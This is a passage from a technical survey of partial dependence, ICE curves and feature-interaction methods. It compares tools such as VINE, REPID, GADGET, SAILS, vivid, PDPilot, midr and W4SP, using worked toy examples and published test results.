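Britton tested VINE on gradient-boosting models of three data sets: 442 diabetes patients, the 506 Boston census tracts and 17,379 hours of bicycle rentals. The rules described VINE's clusters far more accurately than they described random ones. Britton also checked the rules against the H-statistic, which measures how far a two-attribute partial dependence departs from the sum of the two single-attribute ones. Between 60% and 66% of the rules used one of the three attributes that interacted most strongly with the plotted one. By Britton's estimate, choosing attributes at random would give 23% to 30%.

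The third test, which Britton calls the Information Ceiling, measures how well the charts alone can reproduce the model's predictions. For each case, a program reads one value from each attribute's chart, adds these values to the average prediction, and compares the total with the model's prediction. It reads the single line in a partial dependence plot, the case's own curve in an ICE plot, and the subgroup curve whose rule fits the case in VINE. If several rules fit, it takes the mean, and if none fits, it uses the partial dependence. A person would read the charts less precisely, so the score is an upper limit on what someone could learn by using them in this way.

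VINE scored higher than partial dependence on all three data sets and higher than ICE curves on two. On two data sets, ICE curves scored barely better than partial dependence. This is surprising because ICE curves contain more information. Britton suggests that individual curves are unstable and that averaging them smooths out the errors.

The small example suggests another explanation. Each curve is first shifted to have a mean of zero. The table then rebuilds each prediction by adding the values for x and y to the average prediction, which is also zero.

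| Case | Model's prediction | Rebuilt from partial dependence | Rebuilt from ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| C | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Both methods are wrong by 1 in every case. Partial dependence leaves out the interaction, while the ICE curves count it twice, once in the chart for x and again in the chart for y. Without the shift, the ICE curves have an error of 3 for case D. A subgroup curve on real data usually captures only part of an interaction, and counting part of it twice may be more accurate than counting all of it twice. The test is reasonable evidence that VINE's charts hold more information than plain partial dependence plots, but VINE's lead over ICE curves may come partly from the way the test adds up the charts. No users took part in any of the three tests.

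### REPID

VINE clusters the curves and then looks for a description of each cluster. *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) combines the two steps. It uses a decision tree to split the cases on the other attributes, so the splits describe the resulting regions, and it chooses the splits that make the ICE curves within each region as alike as possible.

REPID first shifts each ICE curve to have a mean of zero, so that only its shape counts. It then measures the variation within a region g as

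R(g) = the sum of [cᵢ(x) − c̄(x)]² over all grid values x and all cases i in g

Here cᵢ is the shifted curve of case i, and c̄ is the average of the shifted curves in the region. If all the curves have the same shape, R(g) is zero. The method tries every possible split point of every other attribute, adds the R of the two resulting regions, and chooses the split with the smallest total. It then splits each region in the same way. Herbinger and colleagues prove that R depends only on interactions with the plotted attribute, and not on the separate effects of the other attributes.

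Adding a third attribute z, which the model ignores and which also takes the values −1 and 1, gives the small example eight cases. The shifted ICE curves for x are 0, 0 when y is −1 and −2, 2 when y is 1. Their average is −1, 1, so each curve is 1 away from the average at both grid values, and R is 8 × 2 × 1² = 16. Splitting on z leaves the total at 16, with 8 in each region, while splitting on y reduces it to zero.

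The analyst can limit the depth of the tree and set a minimum number of cases per region. REPID also calculates the improvement from each split, which is the reduction in R divided by the R of the whole data set. It splits a region only if the improvement is at least γ times the improvement from the split that created the region. The analyst chooses γ between 0 and 1.

Herbinger and colleagues illustrate this with 500 simulated cases in which the slope of one attribute is −8, 0, 8 or 16. The slope depends mainly on a second attribute, which has two values, and less on whether a third is positive. For a random forest trained on these data, the tree split first on the second attribute, with an improvement of 0.835, and then split both regions on the third, with improvements of 0.074 and 0.066. The four resulting curves accounted for 97.5% of the original variation. With γ at 0.1, the tree would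 have stopped after the first split, because both later improvements are less than a tenth of 0.835.

On the same data, VINE separated the curves sensibly when it started with two clusters. When it started with five, merging reduced them to three, and two of those still mixed curves of different shapes. VINE's rules can also overlap or leave cases out, so the Information Ceiling test needed special provisions for both. In a tree, every case belongs to exactly one region. But the analyst still has to choose the tree's settings, since γ and the depth limit affect the number of regions much as the number of clusters does in VINE.

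Neither approach works well on the model xyz from an earlier section, where each attribute is −1 or 1. The ICE curves for x rise when y and z have the same sign and fall when they differ. Clustering would separate the rising curves from the falling ones perfectly, but VINE could not describe either cluster with a rule about y or z alone. In REPID, splitting on either y or z leaves equal numbers of rising and falling curves in each region. No first split improves the result, so the tree stops before the second split, which would have separated the curves completely. VINE would at least show that there are two patterns, and the low accuracy of its rules would indicate that they do not explain those patterns.

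As a real example, Herbinger and colleagues used a random forest trained on 891 Titanic passengers. The average predicted chance of survival fell with age until about 20 and then levelled off. REPID split the curve mainly by sex, class and fare. For men in the middle and lower classes, the predicted chance fell steeply from birth until age 20 to 30. For women who paid a high fare or travelled in the upper or middle class, it was high at every age. The regions accounted for 64% of the variation among the ICE curves, so a good deal of interaction remained within them.

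### GADGET

REPID builds a separate tree for each plotted attribute, so ten attributes may produce ten different sets of regions. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) introduced GADGET, which finds one set of regions for several attributes. It calculates R for each attribute and chooses the split that minimises the sum. REPID is the special case of GADGET with one attribute of interest. GADGET can also replace the ICE curves with the short-distance changes that ALE uses, or with SHAP values.

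This choice matters when attributes correlate. Herbinger and colleagues simulated data in which the effect of one attribute changes direction with the sign of another, and trained a neural network on 1,000 cases, repeating this 30 times. With correlations of up to 0.7 between the two attributes, all three versions of GADGET always split first on the right attribute. At 0.9, the ALE version still always did, but the ICE version did in only 70% of the runs. The REPID paper had proved that a correlation between the plotted attribute and the others does not affect the splitting, but the proof is about the formula for R and does not cover the errors that a flexible model makes on combinations of values missing from its training data.

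GADGET also comes with a procedure called PINT that leaves out attributes whose ICE curves seem to differ only because of noise or correlation. PINT shuffles the outcomes among the cases, retrains the model and measures the variation among each attribute's ICE curves, typically 100 or 200 times. It keeps an attribute only if the original model shows more variation than about 95% of the retrained ones. In an example with 57 attributes of 4,601 emails, discarding attributes with nearly parallel curves left 30, and PINT reduced these to 12. GADGET then found five regions that removed 67% of the variation. The retraining takes time and requires access to the training method as well as the model.

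Herbinger and colleagues trained a model on COMPAS data from 3,373 defendants to predict who would receive a high risk score. On average, the predicted risk was only slightly higher for African-American defendants than for white ones. GADGET split the data at age 32 and then by the number of prior crimes, which removed 86% of the variation. The difference between the two ethnic groups, partly hidden by the average, was especially large among older defendants with more prior crimes and younger ones with fewer. The model only imitates the COMPAS scores, so the results are not direct evidence about the commercial system that produced them.

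### How many regions are enough

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) combines VINE, REPID, GADGET and similar methods in one framework. For a gradient-boosting model of bicycle rentals, one level of splits reduced the disagreement between the ICE curves and their averages to 30% of its original size, two levels to 12% and three to 4%, measured on data not used to find the regions. However, three levels can produce eight regions, and so eight curves for each attribute.

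GRANITE can also leave interactions between pairs in place and split only to remove those among three or more attributes. On the bicycle data, this needs one split, between working days and other days. The analyst then looks at the joint effect of hour and temperature in each of the two regions, varying both attributes rather than one.

*Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) introduced a software package that selects which splits to keep. The package adds up the charts' values and measures how much of the variance in a model's predictions the sum reproduces, much as the Information Ceiling does. In a 2026 example with a neural network for bicycle rentals, one curve per attribute reproduced 70.3% of the variance. Splitting only the curves for hour and temperature raised this to 90.2%.

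Effector also avoids the double counting in the small example. Splitting only the curve for working days would have added 5.5 percentage points. After the curve for the hour was split, also splitting the curve for working days would have reduced the total by 4.5 points, because both splits describe the same interaction, so Effector rejected the second split. Gkolemis and colleagues compared ten Python packages in July 2026, and the only other one that could compute regional curves automatically was PyFD, which is research code.

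### SAILS and gradual interactions

Splits work well when an effect switches between two patterns, as it does between working days and weekends, but less well when it changes gradually. Suppose y in the small example is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. The slope of x is 1 + y, so it ranges from 0 to 2. Splitting at y = 0 removes three-quarters of the variation, but the curve for the upper half, which has a slope of 1.5, still represents cases with slopes anywhere from 1 to 2.

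Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026), in *SAILS*, a paper from June 2026, describe the form of an interaction without dividing the cases into subgroups. Their method also examines one chosen attribute at a time:

1. Divide the attribute's range into intervals, and calculate how much each case's prediction changes across its own interval, as in ALE. Dividing by the width of the interval gives a slope for each case.
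2. In each interval, fit an additive model that predicts the slope from the other attributes. The chosen attribute is almost constant within an interval, so any differences in slope must come from interactions.
3. Test whether each attribute's term in these additive models differs from zero, and combine the results across intervals.
4. Compare each term between intervals to determine the form of the interaction.

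In the small example, the additive model would return 1 + y in every interval. The 1 is the separate effect of x, and the y shows how the other attribute changes the slope. SAILS distinguishes three forms of interaction:

| Form | Example | Term for y in different intervals of x |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | xy | The same curve |
| Product-separable | x²y | The same shape at different scales |
| Non-separable | sin(πxy) | Different shapes |

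"Linear" refers only to the chosen attribute, so x multiplied by any function of y counts as linear. For the first two forms, SAILS can draw the interaction as a single curve with the other attribute on the horizontal axis. Otherwise it draws one curve for each interval of the chosen attribute.

Heiß and colleagues tested SAILS on known formulas with nine attributes, three of which had no effect, using 30 samples of 1,000 cases. When the attributes were independent and interacted only in pairs, SAILS found the interacting attributes with very few false alarms and distinguished the three forms of interaction perfectly. It also excluded an attribute that had no effect but a correlation of about 0.85 with the chosen one. Another attribute had the same correlation but did interact, and SAILS could not test that interaction for product-separability because no single value of the attribute occurred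 in every interval. When the formula included interactions among three attributes, SAILS classified no interaction as product-separable. Results for trained models are harder to judge because nobody knows exactly which interactions those models have learned.

Heiß and colleagues also applied SAILS to a model of electricity consumption in Tetouan, Morocco, with solar radiation as the chosen attribute. All six other attributes easily passed the test for interaction, so the test did not narrow the list. None fitted either of the two simpler forms, although wind speed came close to being product-separable. The curves for the hour of the day were more informative, showing that low radiation raised the predicted consumption during the day, which fits the use of electric lights under overcast skies.

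SAILS currently works only for models that predict a number, and it analyses interactions only between pairs of attributes. Heiß and colleagues treat its significance tests as a rule of thumb, because a model's predictions lack the random noise that such tests assume. They also haven't proved that the terms of the additive models match the true interactions.

### Reading a second attribute from subgroup curves

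Subgroup curves can show that the effect of x depends on y, and roughly where it changes. They do not show how changing y would affect a case, because each curve describes a different set of cases. Defendants with many prior crimes may differ from those with few in other ways, so comparing their curves is not the same as changing a defendant's number of prior crimes.

GADGET shifts the curves in its plots to a common mean, which makes such comparisons even riskier. In the small example, the shifted line for y = −1 is flat at 0, and the one for y = 1 rises from −2 to 2. At x = −1, the line for y = 1 is 2 lower than the line for y = −1, yet changing y from −1 to 1 there leaves the prediction at −1.

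## Finding and showing the pairs that matter, 2021 to 2025

A heatmap shows how a prediction changes when two attributes both change, which subgroup curves cannot show. The problem is choosing which heatmaps to look at. Eight attributes form 28 pairs, and 50 attributes form 1,225. At 12 charts to a page, the heatmaps for 50 attributes would fill 103 pages, and probably only a handful would show a strong interaction. A tool therefore needs a score to rank the pairs and a layout to display the highest-ranked ones.

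### The H-statistic

The usual score is the H-statistic, which Friedman and Popescu defined in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. It measures how much of a pair's joint effect is left after subtracting the two single effects. For attributes j and k,

H² = the sum of [PDⱼₖ − PDⱼ − PDₖ]² / the sum of [PDⱼₖ]²

Both sums run over the cases. Each partial dependence function is shifted to have a mean of zero, then evaluated at each case's own values. The table shows the calculation for the small example, x + y + xy.

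| Case | Joint effect | x alone | y alone | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| B | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| C | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of squares | 12 | | | 4 |

H² is 4/12, so a third of the variation in the joint effect comes from the interaction. Without an interaction, H² would be zero.

Computing the score takes a lot of computation because each case requires its own point on the joint surface, and each point is an average over all the cases. With 1,000 cases, that means a million predictions per pair. At 300,000 predictions a second, scoring 1,225 pairs would take more than an hour.

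Friedman and Popescu suggest testing single attributes first. For each attribute, the analyst takes the model's full prediction and subtracts both the partial dependence on that attribute and the partial dependence on all the others together. If anything remains, the attribute interacts with at least one other. Only attributes that pass this test go on to the pairwise test, so if 10 out of 50 pass, there are 45 pairs to test. Another version of the statistic tests for interactions among three attributes by removing all their single and pairwise effects.

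Testing single attributes first also detects interactions that the pairwise score misses. In the model xyz, no pair has any joint effect, so H² for a pair is zero divided by zero. The score for each attribute against the rest and the score for all three together are both 1, the maximum.

### False alarms

H² is a share of the pair's own joint effect, so it can be high for a pair that hardly affects the prediction. The next table compares three models in which x and y are again −1 or 1. The last column shows the square root of the average squared remainder, without the denominator used in H².

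| Model | H² | H without the denominator |
|---|---|---|
| x + y + xy | 0.33 | 1 |
| 10x + 10y + xy | 0.005 | 1 |
| 0.01xy | 1 | 0.01 |

The first two models contain the same interaction, but H² is nearly zero in the second because the single effects are so large. The third model barely responds to either attribute, yet it has the highest H². Friedman and Popescu knew that their statistic does not measure importance, and proposed dividing by the variation of the whole model's predictions for analysts who want to measure it.

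The practical problem in the third row appears in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018), where Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy trained boosted trees on simulated data with ten attributes. Five affected the outcome, and the only true interaction was between the first two. To their surprise, H was highest for two pairs of irrelevant attributes. The model's predictions barely depended on those attributes, so the denominators were close to zero and small irregularities in the curves produced large scores.

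Their own measure ranked the true pair first. It holds one attribute at a series of fixed values, measures how much the curve for the other attribute varies at each, and treats a change in that amount as a sign of interaction. It would miss an interaction that changes the curve's direction but not how much it varies. For example, if the model is xy and both attributes are −1 or 1, the curve for x falls by 2 when y is −1 and rises by 2 when y is 1.

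Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021), in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, use the H-statistic without its denominator. They trained a random forest on 1,000 cases generated from the same formula. The ordinary H-statistic showed the true interaction, but also many strong interactions among irrelevant attributes. Most of these false interactions disappeared without the denominator.

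Dropping the denominator does not help when attributes correlate. Inglis and colleagues changed one attribute so that its correlation with another was about 0.92, and the forest then showed a moderate interaction between the two that was not in the formula. Friedman and Popescu had explained that such an interaction can appear because, if the outcome depends on x² and y is nearly equal to x, a model can fit the data just as well by using xy.

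For tree models, they suggest a change to the training that favours splitting again on attributes already used higher up the same branch. This makes it harder for two correlated attributes to end up in one rule. For any model, they also describe a way to find out how large H would be by chance:

1. Fit an additive model, which has no interactions, to the real data.
2. Shuffle its errors among the cases and add them to its predictions, which gives artificial outcomes without interactions.
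3. Train the full model on the artificial outcomes and compute H.
4. Repeat this many times, and compare the real H with the results.

The artificial data keep the original correlations between attributes, so the comparison accounts for false interactions caused by those correlations. But the analyst has to retrain the model for every artificial data set, which few people will do while exploring a model on a screen.

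### Importance and interaction in one display

Inglis and colleagues designed four displays that start from these scores. Their R package, *vivid* (Inglis, Parnell and Hurley, 2022), works with any model that can return predictions. The plots are static, and the team lists interactive graphics as future work.

The first display is a heatmap with a row and a column for each attribute. Green cells on the diagonal show how important each attribute is, and purple cells elsewhere show how strongly each pair interacts. By default, vivid measures importance by shuffling an attribute's values and recording how much the model's error grows. Showing both scores together helps the analyst avoid discarding an attribute that matters mainly through an interaction.

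With many attributes, the order of the rows decides whether anyone can read the heatmap. vivid first clusters attributes that interact strongly, so that they sit next to each other. It then arranges the clusters so that attributes with a high value of

w = λ₁ × importance + λ₂ × strongest interaction

come first. The two λs put importance and interaction on the same scale. The dark cells gather in the top left corner, and the analyst can cut off the rest.

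The second display is a network with a circle for each attribute and a line for each pair. Larger, darker circles mean more importance, and thicker, darker lines mean stronger interaction. Removing the weak lines leaves a small diagram of the attributes that interact strongly. This can be easier to read than the heatmap, where two interacting attributes may still end up far apart.

Both displays describe a model, and they can look different for another model of the same data. Inglis and colleagues compared a random forest with boosted trees on the Boston house price data. The share of lower-status residents was the most important attribute in both models, but it interacted most strongly with the crime rate in the forest and with nitrogen oxide pollution in the boosted trees. An analyst who had trained only one of the models could easily have mistaken its strongest interaction for a fact about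 the housing market.

### All pairs, or a path through a few

The other two displays contain partial dependence plots, because a score does not show what an interaction looks like. The third display is a matrix. Each chart on the diagonal shows up to 30 ICE curves for one attribute, along with their average. Heatmaps of the pairs are above the diagonal, and scatterplots of the actual cases for the same pairs are below it, so an analyst can compare each heatmap with the data behind it.

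vivid also masks the parts of each heatmap that lie outside the convex hull of the cases, which is the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around the points in the scatterplot. This removes empty corners. It does not remove every empty area, because a rubber band around a curved strip of points also encloses the space inside the curve.

In their own example, Inglis and colleagues trained a random forest on data about 777 American colleges to predict how many new students enrol. The heatmap of scores and the network both indicated strong interactions among three attributes: applications, acceptances and the number of full-time undergraduates. The matrix's scatterplots showed that all three correlate closely, and its partial dependence heatmaps showed no sign of interaction. Inglis and colleagues concluded that the high interaction scores were probably spurious.

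A matrix grows with the square of the number of attributes. The fourth display shows only the high-scoring pairs, arranged in a zigzag in which each heatmap shares an axis with the next. Marius Hofert and Wayne Oldford had invented the layout for scatterplots. vivid builds the path from the network:

1. Remove every line whose score is below a cutoff.
2. Start with the strongest remaining line, and draw the heatmap for its two attributes.
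3. Continue from the second attribute along another line that the path has not yet used, preferring strong ones, and draw the next heatmap against the shared axis.
4. Go on until the path has covered every line.

In the college data, six pairs among five attributes passed the cutoff. The path covers each pair exactly once, going from full-time undergraduates to acceptances, to applications, back to full-time undergraduates, then to private status, back to acceptances and finally to part-time undergraduates.

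Such a path exists only when the network is connected and no more than two attributes have an odd number of lines. Here only two attributes do: full-time undergraduates, with three lines, and part-time undergraduates, with one. When more than two have an odd number, the algorithm has to repeat a pair or add one that did not pass the cutoff. In the boosted-tree model of Boston prices, 8 of the 21 pairs among seven attributes passed, and the path took ten heatmaps to cover them. One of the additions paired the distance to employment centres with the pupil–teacher ratio, which was of little interest. Another setting, which takes the pairs strictly in order of strength, showed only the eight pairs but split them into four separate pieces.

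The longest demonstration uses boosted trees trained to predict a cervical cancer diagnosis from the medical records of 858 patients. The strongest interaction was between age and number of pregnancies. Many pregnancies went with a lower predicted risk in middle-aged patients and a higher one in younger and older patients. Few patients were over 43, so the result for older patients rests on little data. The model was also weak. It was right for 93% of the test cases, but it gave a low risk to most patients, including those who had cancer.

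Inglis and colleagues draw attention to two attributes in this model, the number of sexually transmitted diseases and the number of sexual partners. Both had low importance but appeared to interact strongly, so an analyst who selected attributes by importance might have wrongly dropped them. In the zigzag display, however, the heatmap for this pair was flat. For another high-scoring pair, age and a history of genital warts, the two curves were parallel. At least two of the eight pairs that passed the cutoff therefore showed no visible interaction.

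The small samples used to compute the scores may be part of the reason. To save time, Inglis and colleagues computed the scores for this model from 30 randomly selected patients, which took 16 seconds on a laptop. For the college data they used 20 colleges, and the slower random forest still took 79 seconds. These examples support using H to choose which heatmaps to examine, but not reporting the scores without examining the heatmaps. Inglis and colleagues did not test the displays with users.

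### PDPilot

Analysts using vivid have to write more code to see which cases lie behind a curve. In 2025, Daniel Kerrigan, Brian Barr and Enrico Bertini published *PDPilot*, an interactive tool that combines ranking, filtering and clustering. It runs inside Jupyter notebooks, where many data scientists write and run their code.

In PDPilot, the analyst first calls a function that does all the computing, then opens the display with the results. PDPilot's *API*, the reference for these functions, lists the first function's outputs as the partial dependence and ICE plots, the measures for ranking them, and the clusters of ICE curves. By default, PDPilot uses a grid of 20 evenly spaced values for each numerical attribute and divides the curves in each ICE plot into two to five clusters. It clusters the curves either by their step-by-step changes, much as VINE does, or by their heights after moving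 them all to a common starting point.

It also computes the plots for pairs unless the analyst turns this off. For 50 attributes and 1,000 cases, the single curves require a million predictions, which take about three seconds at 300,000 a second. The pairs require 490 million, which take about 27 minutes. The analyst can spread this work over several processors and save the results to a file.

The analyst can sort the plots by importance, which puts the most influential attributes on the first page, or filter them. For the shape filter, PDPilot labels the average curve of each numerical or ordered attribute as positive, negative or mixed. It labels few curves as mixed when the tolerance is 0, and more as the tolerance rises towards its maximum of 0.5. This is consistent with a rule that compares a curve's rises with its falls. Under such a rule, the default tolerance of 0.15 might mean that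 a curve counts as positive if rises make up more than 65% of its total movement.

This kind of filter helps analysts check a model against what they already know. Someone who expects house prices to rise with floor area can list all the negative curves and look for attributes that should not be there. But the label describes only the average curve, which may fit few of the cases.

*PDPilot*'s most useful function for finding interactions is linking its plots. When the analyst selects a cluster of ICE curves in one plot, *PDPilot* highlights the same cases in every other plot. Above each plot, it draws the attribute's histogram for those cases over the histogram for the whole data set. In an example with house prices from Ames, Iowa, the analyst has selected a cluster of curves for basement area, and the green lines and histograms show how else those houses differ from the rest.

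In the small example, the ICE curves for x form two clusters, one flat and one rising. Selecting the rising cluster highlights cases B and D. In the histogram for x, one is at −1 and the other at 1, the same spread as in the full data, but in the histogram for y, both are at 1. The analyst can see from this that y determines whether x matters, and can open the heatmap for that pair.

VINE gets the same information from an automatic rule, whereas PDPilot relies on the analyst to read the histograms. The analyst can notice patterns that a single split would miss, such as a cluster confined to the middle of an attribute's range. Correlated attributes make the histograms harder to interpret. If the highlighted houses are large, the histograms for floor area, number of rooms and garage size will probably all differ from the overall ones, and any of these attributes could explain the shape of the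 curves.

The histograms also don't help with the model xyz. The curves for x rise when y and z have the same sign, so half of the highlighted cases have y = 1 and half have y = −1, and the same is true of z. Both histograms therefore have the same shape as for the full data. A scatterplot of y against z would show the pattern immediately, because the highlighted cases would be in two opposite corners.

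Kerrigan and colleagues used PDPilot to study how seven machine-learning practitioners apply ranking, filtering and clustering when they analyse a model. Practitioners suit the study because the tool assumes that its users can write code and already have a model. Watching seven people can reveal how they work and where a display confuses them, but seven is too few to estimate how often users would find an important interaction or mistake a correlated attribute for an interacting one.

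### The pair effect on its own

A heatmap of partial dependence mixes the interaction with the two single effects. If the single effects are large, the colours mostly run from one corner to the opposite one, and a moderate interaction is hard to see. Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, present an R package that separates the three parts. It approximates the model by a sum:

prediction ≈ constant + one function for each attribute + one function for each pair

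The package chooses the functions that minimize the squared differences from the model's predictions. It also requires each pair function to average zero at every value of either attribute, which keeps the effects of single attributes out of the pair functions. Iwasawa and Matsumori, who introduced the method, call it maximum interpretation decomposition.

For the small example, the constant is zero, the single functions are x and y, and the pair function is xy:

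| | y = −1 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x = −1 | 1 | −1 |
| x = 1 | −1 | 1 |

On a heatmap of this table, two opposite corners are high and the other two are low, which is the usual sign of an interaction. This heatmap shows where the combined effect differs from the sum of the single effects. The heatmap of the full joint effect shows what the model predicts, and it has three equal cells and one high one. A reader who sees only the first heatmap might think that moving from x = −1 to x = 1 lowers the prediction when y is −1, although the prediction stays the same. The two-attribute ALE plots have the same drawback, but midr can add the single effects back with one setting.

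The package also reports how much of the variation in the model's predictions the sum does not reproduce. For a neural network with ten attributes, this was 0.1% on the data used for the decomposition and 0.5% on new data, so the plots left out very little. For the model xyz it would be 100%, which a user could not tell from the heatmaps alone because they would all be flat.

Another advantage is that midr uses only the model's predictions for real cases. Two models that agree on every case that can occur get the same decomposition, however much they differ on impossible ones. When Asashiba and colleagues repeated Apley's simulation with 50 neural networks, the single effects from midr were close to the true ones every time, as were the ALE curves. The pair functions still cover combinations with no cases, but the analyst can draw only the points where cases exist.

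The method needs only one prediction per case, so it suits slow models. Most of the time goes into fitting the functions. With 10,000 cases, this took 2 to 5 seconds for 8 attributes and 18 to 55 seconds for 16, except with one algorithm, which took half an hour. Those runs used a coarse grid of 5 by 5 values for each pair and estimated 3,400 numbers for 16 attributes. With 50 attributes, the same settings would require estimating almost 32,000 numbers, so an analyst would have to choose in advance which pairs to include.

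### Sobol indices as a first screen

One way to choose pairs is to look for attributes that interact with any other attribute, as Friedman and Popescu suggested. *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* (Schuler, 2025) describes SAInT, a program that shows this information to people who do not write code. The user loads a table and selects the attributes. SAInT trains several models, picks the one with the lowest error and draws two bars for each attribute.

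The bars show Sobol indices, which divide the variance of the model's predictions among the attributes. The first-order index is the share that an attribute accounts for alone. The total index also includes the attribute's interactions with all the others. If the total is much higher than the first-order index, the attribute interacts with at least one other attribute.

In the small example, the predictions have a variance of 3. The partial dependence of x takes the values −1 and 1, with a variance of 1, so the first-order index of x is 1/3. The interaction xy accounts for another third of the variance, so the total index of x is 2/3. The gap between the two indices, 1/3, equals H² because, for independent attributes, this gap is Friedman and Popescu's score for one attribute against the rest. In the model xyz, each attribute has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1, so the bars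 would flag all three.

An analyst with 50 attributes would have 50 pairs of bars to read instead of 1,225 scores. The bars don't show which attributes interact with each other, so the analyst still has to test pairs of the attributes that have large gaps between their two bars. SAInT estimates the indices with a method that varies all attributes at once, each at its own frequency, and looks for those frequencies in the predictions. On a table of 100,000 cases, the calculation took 0.9 seconds on an inexpensive laptop.

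Strong correlation distorts this result too. Schuler notes that correlated attributes share the effect between them, which makes each look less influential, and SAInT displays a warning when it detects this. This may have happened in the demonstration, which used data on 891 Titanic passengers. Class, age and the number of siblings or spouses aboard came out as the most influential attributes, ahead of sex. This is odd, because sex was one of the two main factors in the explanations of individual passengers, and REPID's first splits of the Titanic data also relied on it. SAInT had turned sex into two perfectly correlated columns, one for male and one for female, so each probably received only part of the effect. Varying the columns separately would also create passengers who are both male and female, or neither.

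Schuler used the indices to decide which attributes to drop from the model, but did not investigate any of the gaps between the bars to find an interacting pair. The program had not yet been tested in a user study, so there is no evidence on whether people without programming experience can interpret the gaps correctly.

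## Three or more attributes varied together, 2022 and 2023

A heatmap has no axis left for a third attribute, and computing partial dependence for every set of three attributes takes far longer than for every pair. Researchers have tried to address these limits in two ways. Angelini and colleagues compute higher orders only where a simpler plot is inadequate, then average the results until they fit on one or two axes. Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, combine a group of attributes into a single axis.

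### Going up an order only where necessary

In the usual procedure, which Angelini and colleagues take from Molnar's textbook, the analyst computes all the first-order curves, looks at them, computes the second-order plots in one batch and stops. Their own framework is a loop of eight steps:

1. Rank the attributes, for example by how much their curves vary, and set aside those at the bottom.
2. Study the plots of the remaining attributes alongside the distribution of the cases.
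3. Sort the cases into subgroups, to check whether an average hides different trends.
4. Decide which plots are accurate enough to keep.
5. For the others, calculate how accurate the plot is at each grid value.
6. Pick out the ranges of values where it is inaccurate.
7. Compute a higher-order partial dependence for those ranges.
8. Add the accepted plots to an overview, and go round again if necessary.

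Steps 1, 3, 5 and 7 are mostly automated, and the analyst makes the decisions in steps 2, 4 and 6. The analyst can skip any step.

A first-order curve is "accurate" here if it is consistent with higher-order plots that include the same attribute, whether or not the model's predictions are correct. An analyst can accept a curve immediately only if nearly all the cases follow one trend and no other attribute correlates with the one on the axis. Otherwise, the analyst computes a second-order plot and compares the two. If they agree, the analyst puts the simpler first-order curve in the overview.

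The finished overview can therefore combine partial dependence of different orders. One attribute may need only a line, two others a heatmap, and a fourth may have to be varied together with two more attributes over half of its range. Limiting the range saves computation. With 20 grid values per attribute, a full third-order partial dependence covers 8,000 combinations, but only 2,000 if just 5 values of one attribute need it.

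W4SP, the framework's prototype, gives each attribute a column. The top of the column shows the attribute's first-order partial dependence as a coloured strip, like Prospector's bars, with a bar chart of the number of cases at each value. Half-circles replace bars too short to see, so the analyst can tell a value with few cases from a value with none. Strips for the subgroups come next, followed by strips that indicate where each of the other attributes matters. Clicking one of these last strips opens the heatmap for that pair of attributes.

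### Five trends for yes-or-no predictions

For step 3, W4SP sorts an attribute's ICE curves into five groups. The method requires a numerical attribute and a model that predicts either 0 or 1, so that each curve is a row of zeros and ones.

| Group | Predictions as the attribute rises |
|---|---|
| Negative | 0 throughout |
| Positive | 1 throughout |
| Increasing | 0 up to some value, then 1 |
| Decreasing | 1 up to some value, then 0 |
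| Alternating | Any other pattern |

Each group gets a strip that shows the average of its curves. The average of these strips, weighted by the number of cases in each group, is the ordinary partial dependence.

Suppose the small example, x + y + xy, predicts 1 when the result is above zero. The curves for x are then 0, 0 for cases A and C, and 0, 1 for cases B and D. W4SP would put A and C in the negative group and B and D in the increasing group, while the average curve would rise from 0 to 0.5.

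Unlike clustering, this sorting doesn't require computing the distance between every pair of curves or choosing the number of groups. But the groups are coarse. For example, a patient whose prediction switches from 0 to 1 at age 25 and another whose prediction switches at 70 both count as increasing. W4SP also doesn't produce a rule that describes each subgroup in terms of the other attributes, as VINE and REPID do. Each of its bar charts compares a subgroup with the whole data set only on the attribute in that chart's column.

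### Where a second attribute matters

To find out where a first-order curve is inaccurate, W4SP compares it with a second-order partial dependence. For each value v of the first attribute, it calculates the mean absolute error:

error(v) = the average of |PD(v, w) − PD(v)| over all grid values w of the second attribute

In the small example, the first-order partial dependence of x is −1 at x = −1 and 1 at x = 1. In the joint table, both values in the row for x = −1 are −1, so the error there is 0. The values in the row for x = 1 are −1 and 3, each 2 away from the curve, so the error there is 2. A higher-order partial dependence is therefore needed only at x = 1.

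Angelini and colleagues also use this error to estimate how strongly two attributes interact, but it works less well for that. The next table gives the errors for four models in which each attribute is independently −1 or 1.

| Model | Error at x = −1 | Error at x = 1 | Do x and y interact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y + xy | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| x + y | 1 | 1 | No |
| xy | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| xyz | 0 | 0 | Yes, through z |

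The second and third models have the same errors, although one has no interaction and the other has only an interaction. This is because the error includes the separate effect of y, which the H-statistic subtracts.

W4SP partly allows for this by comparing in both directions. If y changes the plot for x a lot but x hardly changes the plot for y, Angelini and colleagues attribute the joint effect to y alone. If both changes are large, they conclude that the two attributes interact strongly. With the model x + y, both changes are large, so an analyst would have to open the heatmap to see that x and y don't interact.

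To put the errors on a scale from 0 to 1, they divide each difference by the largest one possible at that value:

influence(v) = 1 − the average of |PD(v, w) − PD(v)| / max[PD(v) − p_min, p_max − PD(v)]

Here p_min and p_max are the lowest and highest predictions, −1 and 3 in the small example. The formula gives an influence of 1 at x = −1, where y makes no difference, and 0 at x = 1, where y makes the largest possible difference. These values are reversed, because Angelini and colleagues define influence in words as the dissimilarity between the two plots. The "1 −" in their accepted manuscript is probably a mistake, and removing it gives the correct values, 0 at x = −1 and 1 at x = 1.

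### From a cube to a heatmap

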